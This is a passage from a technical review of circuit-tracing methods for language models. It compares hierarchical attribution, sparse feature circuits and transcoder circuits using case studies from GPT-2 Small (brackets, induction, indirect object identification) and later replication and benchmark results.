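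The two approaches differ when a node loses some but not all of its routes. If a leaf has a score of 0.8, half of which comes through a dropped node, the cleanup keeps the leaf at 0.8, while hierarchical attribution lowers its score to 0.4 and drops it. Comparing the two approaches on the same sentences would show whether this rescoring is worthwhile. The 20-sentence test can't show this because its baseline only removes nodes by their original scores.

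Logit recovery is also a doubtful measure when the threshold discards negative contributions. A circuit can reach 100% by omitting equal amounts of positive and negative contribution, and above 100%, a higher figure means a worse account. It would be better to report the discarded positive and negative contributions separately, then run the circuits to check whether they still produce the right name.

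Mazur and colleagues provide more of this kind of evidence for their own pruning method in a very different model. They rank nodes by their total influence on the target over all paths and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of that influence, then prune the edges in a similar way. This removes more than half of the nodes and about nine tenths of the edges, and raises the average error in the sum by about 4 percentage points. They also changed features chosen from the graphs and asked people to label the resulting images without knowing how each had been produced. When the same number of features was changed, changing those chosen from a graph destroyed the depicted object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together.

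### Tracing attention in a second stage

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the pruned circuit doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. Ge and colleagues address this in a second stage, after pruning. They take the pre-softmax attention scores of the heads that carry important contributions in the circuit and split each score among pairs of features, as He and colleagues had done in Othello-GPT.

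The researcher can then take either feature of an important pair as a new target and repeat the procedure to get another circuit leading back to the embedding. If that circuit passes through other heads, the researcher can trace their attention scores too. Ge and colleagues leave the choice of heads and pairs to the researcher, so this stage is less automatic than the first.

Hierarchical attribution can't simply run backwards through an attention score, because the score multiplies two activations. Suppose a pair of features contributes $0.5 f_p f_q = 3$, with $f_p = 2$ and $f_q = 3$. The gradient is 1.5 with respect to $f_p$ and 1 with respect to $f_q$, so multiplying each gradient by its activation gives both features a score of 3. These scores sum to 6, twice the actual contribution, so the leaf-sum theorem fails. Treating the pair as one item with a score of 3 avoids the double counting,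 but doesn't determine how to divide that score between the two features.

The two stages also measure credit in different units. The first stage may assign a name feature 3 units of the output logit, while the second assigns a pair of features 3 units of an attention score. The method does not convert one into the other because it never traces the softmax, so it cannot be used to determine whether the copied name or the features that made the head attend to it mattered more. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats these as two separate problems and does not interpret the attention head as a whole.

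Comparing two runs can put the effects of attention and value on one scale. Suppose masking lowers a head's attention to a token from 0.9 to 0.3 and the value it reads there from 2 to 1. The head's output from that token then falls from 1.8 to 0.3, a drop of 1.5. Liang and colleagues multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other. The value's share of the drop is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ and the attention's share is $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$, which add up to the full 1.5. Their backward pass then carries the attention's share through the softmax, which accounts for the competition between tokens that the pairwise scores leave out.

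## The circuits found in GPT-2 Small

Ge and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small keeps track of brackets, repeats an earlier sequence, and chooses the right name in the John-and-Mary sentences. They traced the first two behaviours by hand, starting with the direct contributions to one feature and then examining those to its main contributors. They used hierarchical attribution only for the names, tracing that circuit from the output logit back to the prompt.

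### Brackets

In the dictionary for layer 1's attention output, Ge and colleagues found a feature that activates on tokens inside square brackets, and another for round brackets. Both activate more strongly when brackets are nested more deeply. They traced the square-bracket feature on the template "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4".

Its main contributor was a feature of the layer 0 transcoder that activates on opening brackets. This feature supplied 104.1% of the activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". On average, 83.8% of the contribution passed through head 1 of layer 1. The paper's text describes this feature as activating on the token "1", but this is almost certainly a slip for "[", because the heading of the same passage, the figure caption and the later discussion of attention all refer to opening brackets.

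The opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the activation at "3" because the other contributions add up to a negative number. At "1" and "2" no bracket has closed yet, so almost nothing offsets the opening brackets. By "3" the inner pair has closed, and a second layer 0 feature, which activates on "]", lowers the activation through the same head. If the net activation at "3" is 1, the opening-bracket feature adds 3.14 and everything else subtracts 2.14. The percentage is large because the net activation is small, and it doesn't mean that opening brackets have a stronger effect at "3" than elsewhere.

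Head 1 attends to brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bias, which adds the same vector to the attending side of the score at every position and pairs strongly with the two bracket features. (They write $b_O$, which normally means a head's output bias. An output bias can't affect the head's own attention scores, so they probably meant the query bias, $b_Q$.)

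The paper compares the in-bracket features to a finite state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states, here the levels of nesting. The comparison is loose because an automaton would stay in the same state until the bracket closed. The head instead attends strongly to "[" just after the bracket opens and less as the sentence goes on, and the feature's activation fades with it.

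This circuit is the most likely of the three to hold on other texts. Attention weights and feature activations are never negative, and the rest of the path through the head is the same on every input. The opening-bracket feature can therefore only raise the in-bracket feature through head 1, and the closing-bracket feature can only lower it, though the size of each effect varies with the text.

### Repeating "WebM"

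Induction heads complete repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head attends from the second "A" to the earlier "B" and raises the logit of "B". Ge and colleagues studied this behavior using the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." GPT-2 splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M". They chose a feature that activates on the second "Web" and raises the logits of single capital letters, in this case "M".

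The copied information comes from the first "M". One layer 0 transcoder feature there, L0M88, supplied 35.0% of the target's activation. Seven others, which mark the token either as "M" or as a single capital letter, supplied another 33.0%. Ge and colleagues did not list the contributors that supplied the remaining activation, about a third of the total. Most of the contribution passed through head 5.1 (layer 5, head 1).

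To explain why this head attends to the first "M", they split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The top pairs match a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a feature at "M" that marks the previous token as "Web". The feature at "M" gets its information mainly through head 2.2, which attends to the previous token. That head's attention depends on layer 0 features that collect information from the position embeddings. The chain agrees with the standard account of induction and adds the specific features that each head reads and writes.

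However, it may leave out part of the match. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that head 5.1 specialises in longer repeats, where at least two tokens before the current position match. On random repeated tokens, its average attention to the correct earlier token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the repeat was that long. When they replaced the second-to-last matching token in real text with a random one, head 5.1's average fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5, another induction head in the same layer, still averaged 0.43.

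In the "WebM" sentence, "in Web" comes before both occurrences of "M". If head 5.1 behaves here as it does elsewhere, the match on "Web" would not be enough without the earlier "in". The top pairs do not show this because they leave out the competition between tokens. Replacing the first "in" with another word would test it.

Ge and colleagues also noted that induction features form a very large family. Kissane and colleagues measured such a family in a two-layer model. They selected 586 features produced mainly by one induction head and checked whether each activated on repeats of its token pair but not on the first occurrence. Of these, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features to which that head contributed little.

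### Indirect object identification

The John-and-Mary task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the heads that perform it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using 15 sentence templates with the names in either order. In their account, early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and the S-inhibition heads carry this information to the final "to", where it shifts the name movers' attention from "John" to "Mary".

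Ge and colleagues ran hierarchical attribution on one sentence in each order and sorted the important features into groups, which they matched to known heads:

| Feature group | What the features do | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding | Mark what the previous token was | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 |
| Induction | At the second "John", retrieve what followed the first | 5.5, 6.9 |
| Association | At "to", select which earlier entity to retrieve | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 |
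| Name mover | Copy the name to the output | 9.6, 9.9 |

They call the agreement strong, which is fair, but it isn't exact. Kissane and colleagues identify head 4.11 as a previous-token head, so the table's 4.1 may be missing a digit. The table also lacks head 8.6, a known S-inhibition head, and head 10.0, which *ObserverBench* (2026) lists as the third name mover.

The negative name movers (heads 10.7 and 11.10) are missing for a different reason. They lower the logits of names in the prompt, and hierarchical attribution drops features that lower its target. Their absence from the circuit is therefore not evidence that they were inactive.

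### Two name orders, two sets of features

The main new finding is that the two orders use the same heads but different features. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the circuit works as follows:

1. At "Mary", a "consecutive entity" feature marks the name as the second item of an "A and B" pair. It combines the identity of the token with the information that "and" came before it.
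2. At the second "John", an induction feature records that "and" followed the first "John".
3. At the final "to", one feature indicates that a person or thing probably comes next. An association feature combines this with the record from step 2 and directs the name movers towards consecutive entities.
4. The name movers match the association feature with the consecutive entity feature, attend to "Mary" and copy it.

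This can't work when the sentence starts "When Mary and John", because GPT-2's activations at "Mary" can't depend on the "and" that follows. According to Ge and colleagues, "Mary" instead activates a "centre entity" feature, which marks the first occurrence of an important name. GPT-4 described this feature as marking the likely main topic of the article. After the first "John", another feature marks the end of an "A and B" pair, and an induction feature retrieves this information at the second "John". At "to", an association feature for centre entities then directs the name movers to "Mary".

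The repeated "John" also suppresses the association feature for consecutive entities. Because "John" is now the name after "and", that feature would otherwise direct the name movers to the wrong person. But the graph omits inactive features, and Ge and colleagues don't describe measuring the suppression separately.

The two circuits differ in how they mark "Mary" and how they direct the name movers to it. In the paper's own list, the features for "John", "and" and "Mary", the one that signals an expected entity, and the one that marks "John" as the previous token play the same role in both circuits. The paper therefore overstates the contrast when it describes the circuits as consisting of completely different features.

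Their claim that earlier work did not distinguish the two orders is also not quite right. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), drawing on Wang and colleagues, describes the main S-inhibition signal as steering the name movers away from either the first or the second name, depending on where "John" appears. Researchers therefore knew that the signal differed between the orders, but not what information it was based on.

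The paper's evidence for two mechanisms is weak. It comes from one sentence in each order, with features labelled by inspection or by GPT-4. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation "non-rigorous" and acknowledge that the analysis is specific to its inputs. They report no experiment that removes a consecutive entity or centre entity feature to see whether the name movers attend elsewhere. Their 20-sentence test of hierarchical attribution doesn't support the claim either, because it did not compare which features the circuits contained.

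The accuracy of the dictionaries is another concern. When Kissane and colleagues inserted their own attention dictionaries into GPT-2 Small on IOI sentences, those for layers 1 to 6 preserved the model's preference for the right name. Those for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 had noticeable errors, so they did not attempt an end-to-end circuit. Ge and colleagues' end-to-end circuits run through the same late layers, where their attention dictionaries missed 15% to 21% of the variance on ordinary text. Ge and colleagues report no reconstruction scores for IOI sentences.

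### Later tests

Kissane and colleagues provided the first causal evidence in June 2024. They removed the features of layer 5's attention output one at a time at the second "John". Three features mattered most. Two were important in "John and Mary" sentences and appeared to mean "this token occurred earlier, before 'and'". The third was important in "Mary and John" sentences and appeared to mean "this token occurred earlier, after 'and'".

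They then tested this interpretation without dictionaries. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a different sentence. When that sentence had new names and extra filler text but had the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where zeroing those outputs gives 0%. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%. Five other replacements for "and" left between 29% and 68%. The signal evidently depends on "and" far more than on the names or their absolute positions.

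This supports the earlier account's claims that different features matter in the two orders and that the induction step retrieves information about "and". It provides less evidence about what happens at "to". To study that, Kissane and colleagues followed one path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, and split the name mover's attention to the second name into pairs of features. The important features at the second name activate on names that follow "and", so they closely resemble the consecutive entity features.

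The pairs raised attention to the second name in "John and Mary" sentences but lowered it in "Mary and John" sentences. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these attention scores over 100 prompts.

The result for "John and Mary" is close to what Ge and colleagues described. The result for "Mary and John" suggests a simpler mechanism, in which the model avoids the name after "and" and only "Mary" is left. This mechanism doesn't need a centre entity feature. But Kissane and colleagues looked only at attention to the second name, so they could not have detected a signal that favours the first. Both mechanisms could operate together.

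In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) tested the split between name orders on many more sentences. Their method uses no dictionaries. For each head that attends strongly to a token, it finds a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would bring that attention below a threshold. They built 3,000 IOI prompts, divided equally between the two orders and 15 wordings, and traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. When they grouped the GPT-2 Small circuits by similarity, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording.

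Head 9.9 shows the difference most clearly. It appears in the typical circuit for both orders, but the signals it receives at "to" point in roughly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). The signals reaching head 3.2 in one order closely match those reaching head 4.7 in the other, so different heads sometimes serve the same function in the two orders.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model label the signals. In their example where the answer is the second name, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". This is nearly the consecutive entity mechanism, found by a different method. When the answer is the first name, the labels are vaguer and refer to tokens that complete a sequence or mirror an earlier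 element. None mentions a main topic. Franco and colleagues consider these labels only suggestive.

The consecutive entity half of the claim is therefore well supported in GPT-2 Small, but the centre entity half remains untested. Ge and colleagues note that the centre entity feature contains no information about the "and" that follows it, so another prominent name earlier in the text could also attract the name movers' attention. If so, adding a sentence about a third person before "When Mary and John" should draw some attention away from "Mary", and should draw less away when the text reads "When John and Mary". Kissane and colleagues' filler text contained no names, so it did not test this.

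Even a positive result might not extend to other models. Franco and colleagues found that circuits in Pythia-160M group mainly by wording and show little sign of splitting by name order. Circuits in Gemma-2 2B, a larger Google model, do not group cleanly by wording or name order.

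## Hierarchical attribution compared with sparse feature circuits and transcoder circuits

The OpenMOSS team's hierarchical attribution was one of three methods for tracing circuits of dictionary features in language models published between March and June 2024. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to estimate how patching each feature would change the output, then tests the resulting circuits by ablation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) traces transcoder features much as hierarchical attribution does, but relies more on the connections that are the same for every input. The methods differ mainly in whether they describe a replacement model exactly or the original model approximately.

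### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues started with Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. They trained SAEs on its embeddings and on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Writing each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error leaves the model's output unchanged and makes every feature and error a node they can patch.

The method usually takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A metric $m$ measures the behaviour of interest, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect, the change in $m$ when the node takes its value from the other prompt:

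$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Marks and colleagues estimated this effect from gradients instead of rerunning the model for every node. The simplest such estimate is attribution patching.

Because the score depends on a difference between two prompts, a feature that is equally active in both, such as one that predicts a verb of either number, gets a score of zero and drops out of the circuit. The circuit therefore explains why the model prefers "are" to "is", but not why it expects a verb at all. Hierarchical attribution on the single logit of "are" would explain both, and its circuit would include many features unrelated to number.

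Marks and colleagues kept every node whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. Features that push the model towards the wrong verb therefore stay in the circuit, whereas hierarchical attribution drops them. For sentences built from a template, they averaged each node's effect over many examples, so the circuit describes a task instead of a single prompt. However, averaging can merge different mechanisms. GPT-2 Small uses partly different features for the two name orders in the IOI task. If a feature had an effect of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, averaging over an equal mix of both would give 0.5 and hide the fact that the feature matters in only half of the sentences.

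The score of an edge from node $u$ to node $d$ is also a product of gradients,

$$\nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}),$$

with a correction for edges between neighbouring residual streams. If a feature raises another in the next layer's residual stream by 0.9, and 0.2 of that passes through the layer's MLP, the direct edge should get only 0.7. The OpenMOSS graph needs no such correction, because its nodes are the outputs of separate modules and not repeated snapshots of the same stream.

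### Integrated gradients and the "or" gate

Attribution patching uses the gradient at a single point, so it fails when that point is on a flat part of the function. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a path between the two values. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, give the estimate as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\Big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}),$$

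with $N = 10$ equally spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9. When only one prompt is available, zero replaces the patch value.

Averaging the gradient accounts for the "or" gate that ADC could not explain, $c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to each is 1 until both reach 0.5, then 0 because the neuron is off. The average gradient is 0.5, so each input gets a credit of 0.5, and the two credits add up to the actual change in $c$.

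The result is different if only one input moves. With $b$ fixed at 1, $c$ equals 1 whatever the value of $a$, so the gradient is zero along the whole path and $a$ gets zero attribution. The formula above describes a single node and doesn't settle which case applies, but Marks and colleagues state that they can process any number of nodes in parallel if none depends on another, and that the compute required grows with $N$ and the depth of the model. It could be independent of the number of features only if features in the same dictionary moved together. Two inputs from the same dictionary should therefore get 0.5 each, while two inputs from dictionaries at different depths may get zero.

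In practice, the residual-stream dictionaries make the favourable case more common, since both inputs to an MLP will often appear in the last of these dictionaries before it. But the edges from these inputs could still score zero, because the edge formula uses gradients from only the clean run. The circuit would then include the inputs but show no connection between them and the gate's output.

Moving the inputs together has a cost of its own, which is that "and" and "or" become indistinguishable. The table gives the credit for each input when both are 1, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ as the "and" gate and the exact average over the path:

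| Method | "Or" gate | "And" gate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 0 | 1 |
| ADC or attribution patching from zero | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one input moving | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is also the only one that differs from the effect of removing a single input, which the method is meant to estimate. This difference is an improvement for finding the components of a circuit.

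### Faithfulness and completeness

Neither ADC nor hierarchical attribution comes with a test of whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. Marks and colleagues ran such a test by setting every node outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. If $m(C)$ is the average metric with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ that of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ that of a model with every node ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

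$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full preference for the right verb. Completeness is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, $F(M \setminus C)$, and should be close to 0. If it is high, the rest of the model can still do the task, so the circuit is missing something.

On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. In Gemma 2 2B, which Marks and colleagues added for the conference version, the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Ablating only a few nodes of the feature circuits eliminated the models' ability to do the task.

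The tests skip the first third of the circuit because early features respond to particular words, and the test sentences use different words from those used to find the circuit. The tests therefore don't show that the circuit is correct all the way back to the input. The circuits also include error nodes, and removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damages performance.

The circuits that the researchers interpreted are also much less faithful than the best ones. To keep the number of nodes manageable, they chose thresholds that left 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. The circuits suggest a sensible algorithm, in which some features detect the number of the subject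 and others carry this information to the end of the clause, but about four fifths of the models' preference for the right verb depends on unlabelled nodes.

The best evidence that the method finds useful features comes from editing a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance. After some retraining on the original biased data, accuracy on profession reached 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. These results confirm the choice and labels of the features in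 the original model, but they do not test the circuit's edges, which the edit did not use.

### Transcoder circuits

Dunefsky and colleagues used the same kind of MLP replacement as the OpenMOSS team, and likewise split each contribution into an activation that depends on the input and a fixed weight. They trace through attention by carrying the later feature's encoder direction, $\mathbf{e}_Y$, backwards through a head. If the head reads token $j$ from token $i$, that token contributes

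$$A_{ij}\,\big((W_O W_V)^{\top}\mathbf{e}_Y\big)\cdot \mathbf{x}_j .$$

The vector in brackets acts as a new encoder direction at token $j$, and its dot product with each earlier feature's decoder direction gives the fixed part of that feature's contribution. The transcoder method does not need a dictionary for the attention output, so its graphs contain attention heads where the OpenMOSS graphs contain attention features.

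The search starts at a target feature and works backward, keeping only the largest contributors to each feature it reaches. The remaining paths form the circuit. Hierarchical attribution also prunes as it works backward, but this search ranks the contributors to each feature separately. Suppose four features each contribute 1 to the target, and each gets 0.7 of that from its own source and 0.3 from a source they all share. A search that keeps only the largest contributor to each feature misses the shared source, even though that source supplies 1.2 in total, more than any other. Hierarchical attribution adds up the shared source's contributions along all four routes before deciding whether to keep it.

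The fixed part is useful even without a search. Multiplying a feature's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list a de-embedding. They used these lists in blind case studies, where they tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. In one study, they traced the circuit for a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small back to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that the feature marks semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that activated it most did contain such semicolons.

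Blind studies guard against a problem in the OpenMOSS case studies, where the researchers knew what each feature responded to before they explained how it arose. In the blind studies, a wrong trace would probably have led to a wrong guess about what activates the feature. However, a trace could lead to the right guess and still assign the wrong weights.

The largest case study uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a number above 37. Earlier work had identified the MLP in layer 10 as important. Dunefsky and colleagues traced one prompt back to that layer's transcoder features, and from there through head 9.1 to earlier features. They then ran the prompt with all 100 start years from 1700 to 1799. The layer 10 features that varied most across these prompts had their strongest connections, through head 9.1, to features for two-digit numbers.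 These connections appeared in the fixed weights alone, even though two-digit numbers make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens. The clearest layer 10 features respond to a range of years and raise the logits of later ones.

To test the explanation, they kept only the $k$ most variable features in the layer 10 transcoder, set the rest to zero and measured how strongly the model still preferred later years. They did the same with the original MLP's neurons. With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder did better than an equal number of neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop, apparently because that feature raises the logits of all years equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

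This intervention covers only one layer, and it selects features by how much they vary instead of by the circuit's attributions. It supports the claim that a few transcoder features can perform the layer's function on this task, but it doesn't test the paths that lead to those features.

### Where the methods differ

| | Sparse feature circuits | Transcoder circuits | Hierarchical attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
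| Model described | Original | With transcoders for MLPs | With transcoders for MLPs |
| Attributions | Estimated from gradients | Exact if attention and normalisation stay fixed | Exact if attention and normalisation stay fixed |
| Scope | Usually a dataset | One prompt, plus weights that hold for all | One prompt |
| Dictionary errors | Nodes with incoming edges | No term in the formulas | Deleted before pruning |
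| Attention patterns | Included in the gradient | Fixed | Fixed, with scores traced separately |
| Negative effects | Kept | Visible as negative weights | Dropped |
| Test by intervention | Ablation of everything outside the circuit | Ablation within one layer | None reported |

A trace in the OpenMOSS graph ends at any error node, but Marks and colleagues calculate edges into their error nodes as well as out of them. Their traces can therefore pass through a part of the model that the dictionary failed to explain and reach interpretable features beyond it.

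But Diego Caples, Jatin Nainani and colleagues argue in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* that keeping error nodes also creates a perverse incentive. The worse a dictionary is, the more information its error contains, yet the error still counts as a single node. In the extreme case, a dictionary that reconstructs nothing would give a tiny, perfectly faithful circuit made up of one error node per activation. Deleting the errors, as the OpenMOSS team did, removes this incentive but leaves less of the output explained.

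Sparse feature circuits have their clearest advantage in handling attention. Their gradients run through the original softmax, so a feature that makes a head attend to "Mary" gets credit in the same units as a feature that supplies the name. The two transcoder methods give no credit for directing attention, and the second stage of hierarchical attribution scores it in different units. But using gradients to put both features on one scale makes the scores less accurate, because the softmax is one of the functions that a gradient approximates poorly.

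Hierarchical attribution and attribution patching take little compute because each needs only one backward pass. Integrated gradients takes far more. In Pythia-70M, where attention and MLP run in parallel, the dictionaries form a chain of 13 steps, so using ten points per step requires about 130 gradient calculations for each pair of prompts. All three methods also require training the dictionaries, which takes a lot of compute.

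### Exact sums against tests on the original model

Ge and colleagues made two criticisms of methods like that of Marks and colleagues. One was that these methods treat nonlinear functions as linear. Ge and colleagues called the method attribution patching, although Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients for their main results. Marks and colleagues had also measured the approximation error by comparing estimated effects with exact ones for individual features and SAE error terms on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved those estimates significantly.

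The criticism is stronger for larger models. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found almost no correlation between ordinary attribution patching and real patching. Good estimates in a six-layer model therefore don't show that plain gradients will work in a model several times as deep.

The other criticism was that ablation triggers self-repair, so its results misrepresent what a component did in the intact model. This applies to the indirect effects that determine which nodes enter a sparse feature circuit, since a node gets a low score if others would compensate for its loss. It applies much less to the faithfulness test, which fixes every node outside the circuit at its average value, so only nodes inside the circuit could compensate. In the completeness test, the rest of the model can compensate, but the test is meant to reveal such backups. Separately, mean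 ablation can still push a model into unusual states.

The reply to the OpenMOSS team is that exact sums in a replacement model don't show what the original model would do. Suppose features A and B almost always occur together, with activations $a = b = 1$. The original MLP reads A and writes $2a$, but the transcoder has learned to read B and write $2b$. The two outputs match on nearly all text, so the reconstruction error is close to zero. An exact trace through the transcoder attributes the whole output to B. Removing B would change the transcoder's output from 2 to 0 but leave the original MLP's output at 2. Nothing in the unmodified run reveals the mistake, but a single intervention on the original model would. A gradient through the original MLP would have correctly attributed the output to A.

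Proponents of each approach are right about the other's weakness, but the two approaches are compatible. A researcher can assign credit to features from an unmodified run, which avoids self-repair, and then ablate in the original model to check that the chosen features matter. Ge and colleagues could have run this check on their 20 IOI sentences.

### Replications and larger models

The most sceptical later report concerns sparse feature circuits. David Udell and collaborators reimplemented the method in GPT-2 Small and tried to explain the model's predictions on five ordinary prompts. The most important feature matched the model's top prediction on only two of them, where the model predicted the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Even for these two, the strongest upstream connections explained little. Of the three upstream features,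 two had no clear meaning and the third responded to casual exclamations. The two prompts also had two of their three upstream features in common.

The sample is tiny, and the replication used a weaker version of the method. It traced single prompts with plain gradients, while Marks and colleagues had mostly used contrasting pairs of prompts with integrated gradients. This may explain why the same features appeared for two unrelated prompts, since a feature that is active on most text cancels out between the prompts in a pair. If so, hierarchical attribution could have the same problem, because it also traces single prompts. Udell found that ablating features with a clear meaning had sensible effects on the logits, so Udell's criticism mainly concerns the edges, which are also the least tested part of the original work.

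Udell concluded that explanatory circuits need dictionaries that span several layers, like the ones in Anthropic's later attribution graphs. The replication doesn't directly support that conclusion, because it didn't test such dictionaries on the same prompts.

Other researchers had more success at scale. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the method to Gemma 1 2B to study how a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. The circuits contained features that detect which task the examples show and features that carry out the task. Activating the features that carry out a task could make the model perform it without any examples, so in this case an intervention confirmed what the features do.

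In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (January 2025), Caples, Nainani and colleagues changed the method substantially. They placed only four SAEs on the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and left out error nodes. They trained a mask to select a small set of features that together preserve the model's performance, instead of scoring features one by one. On tasks including IOI, subject-verb agreement and predicting the output of short Python programs, the masks recovered more performance with fewer features than integrated gradients did. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features.

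They suspected that integrated gradients did worse because thresholding can keep a feature but remove its path to the output. Hierarchical attribution addresses the same problem. They had not tested this explanation on the trained model, but it suggests that choosing nodes jointly matters beyond the 20 IOI sentences on which the OpenMOSS team measured its effect.

The Gemma 9B circuits still led to a useful prediction. When a program looks up a key in a Python dictionary, the model uses features that detect repeated tokens to decide whether the key exists. The researchers therefore wrote a program in which a missing key appeared elsewhere in the text, and the model failed to predict the error message. But with ten layers between sparse dictionaries, the circuit shows which information the model needs at each stage and not how the model computes it, which hierarchical attribution was meant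 to show.

### Scoring the methods side by side

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing the two ways of assigning credit. It uses the agreement task of Marks and colleagues in Llama 3.1 8B to compare integrated gradients with RelP, which fixes the MLP gates essentially as ADC does and adds an adjustment for Llama's multiplicative MLPs. It then tests every circuit by mean ablation in the original model.

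RelP did better in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. For SAE features, the gain was slight with dictionaries on MLP outputs and absent with those on the residual stream. This is the best available evidence that the OpenMOSS team's original way of linearising a model picks out nodes that matter in the model itself, not just in its linearised version. The comparison does not test hierarchical pruning, because Arora and colleagues simply took the nodes with the highest scores.

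The result also weakens the case for dictionaries, because the neurons performed about as well as SAE features at the same circuit size. Much of the earlier gap between them came from what researchers counted as a neuron. Previous comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, while Arora and colleagues used the hidden units before the output matrix, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller. An explanation for Gemma 2 2B therefore probably needs fewer than the 50,000 neurons reported. A smaller circuit isn't necessarily easier to interpret, though. When Marks and colleagues collected interpretability ratings from 0 to 100, random neurons averaged 33 and SAE features from the agreement circuit averaged 62.

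The ranking of attribution methods changes for transcoder features. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, compared several methods on cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many later layers. On IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the 50 highest-scoring features per prompt gave an average faithfulness of 0.27 with a form of attribution patching and 0.15 with RelP. With 200 features, the scores were 0.43 and 0.37. In Gemma 2 2B, the differences were small compared with the variation between prompts. Perhaps RelP has less to correct in transcoders because they have already replaced the MLP neurons.

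The same study offers some support for the OpenMOSS team's distrust of ablation. Patching features one at a time worked well for choosing the first 50, but adding more features this way barely improved the results. Chen, He and Mesgarani found that removing a single feature usually had no measurable effect, so patching could not rank the remaining ones. Ranking features by gradients produced better sets of 100 or 200. Adding a search for pairs of features that matter together helped most when the sets were small. With this search, 50 features matched the fidelity of 75 chosen without it.

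*MIB* (2025) is a shared benchmark for circuit discovery in general, with a public leaderboard. It scores each method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, so that a method is not favoured for doing well at just one size. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Arora and colleagues report that RelP scored best of the attribution methods they ran on the benchmark.

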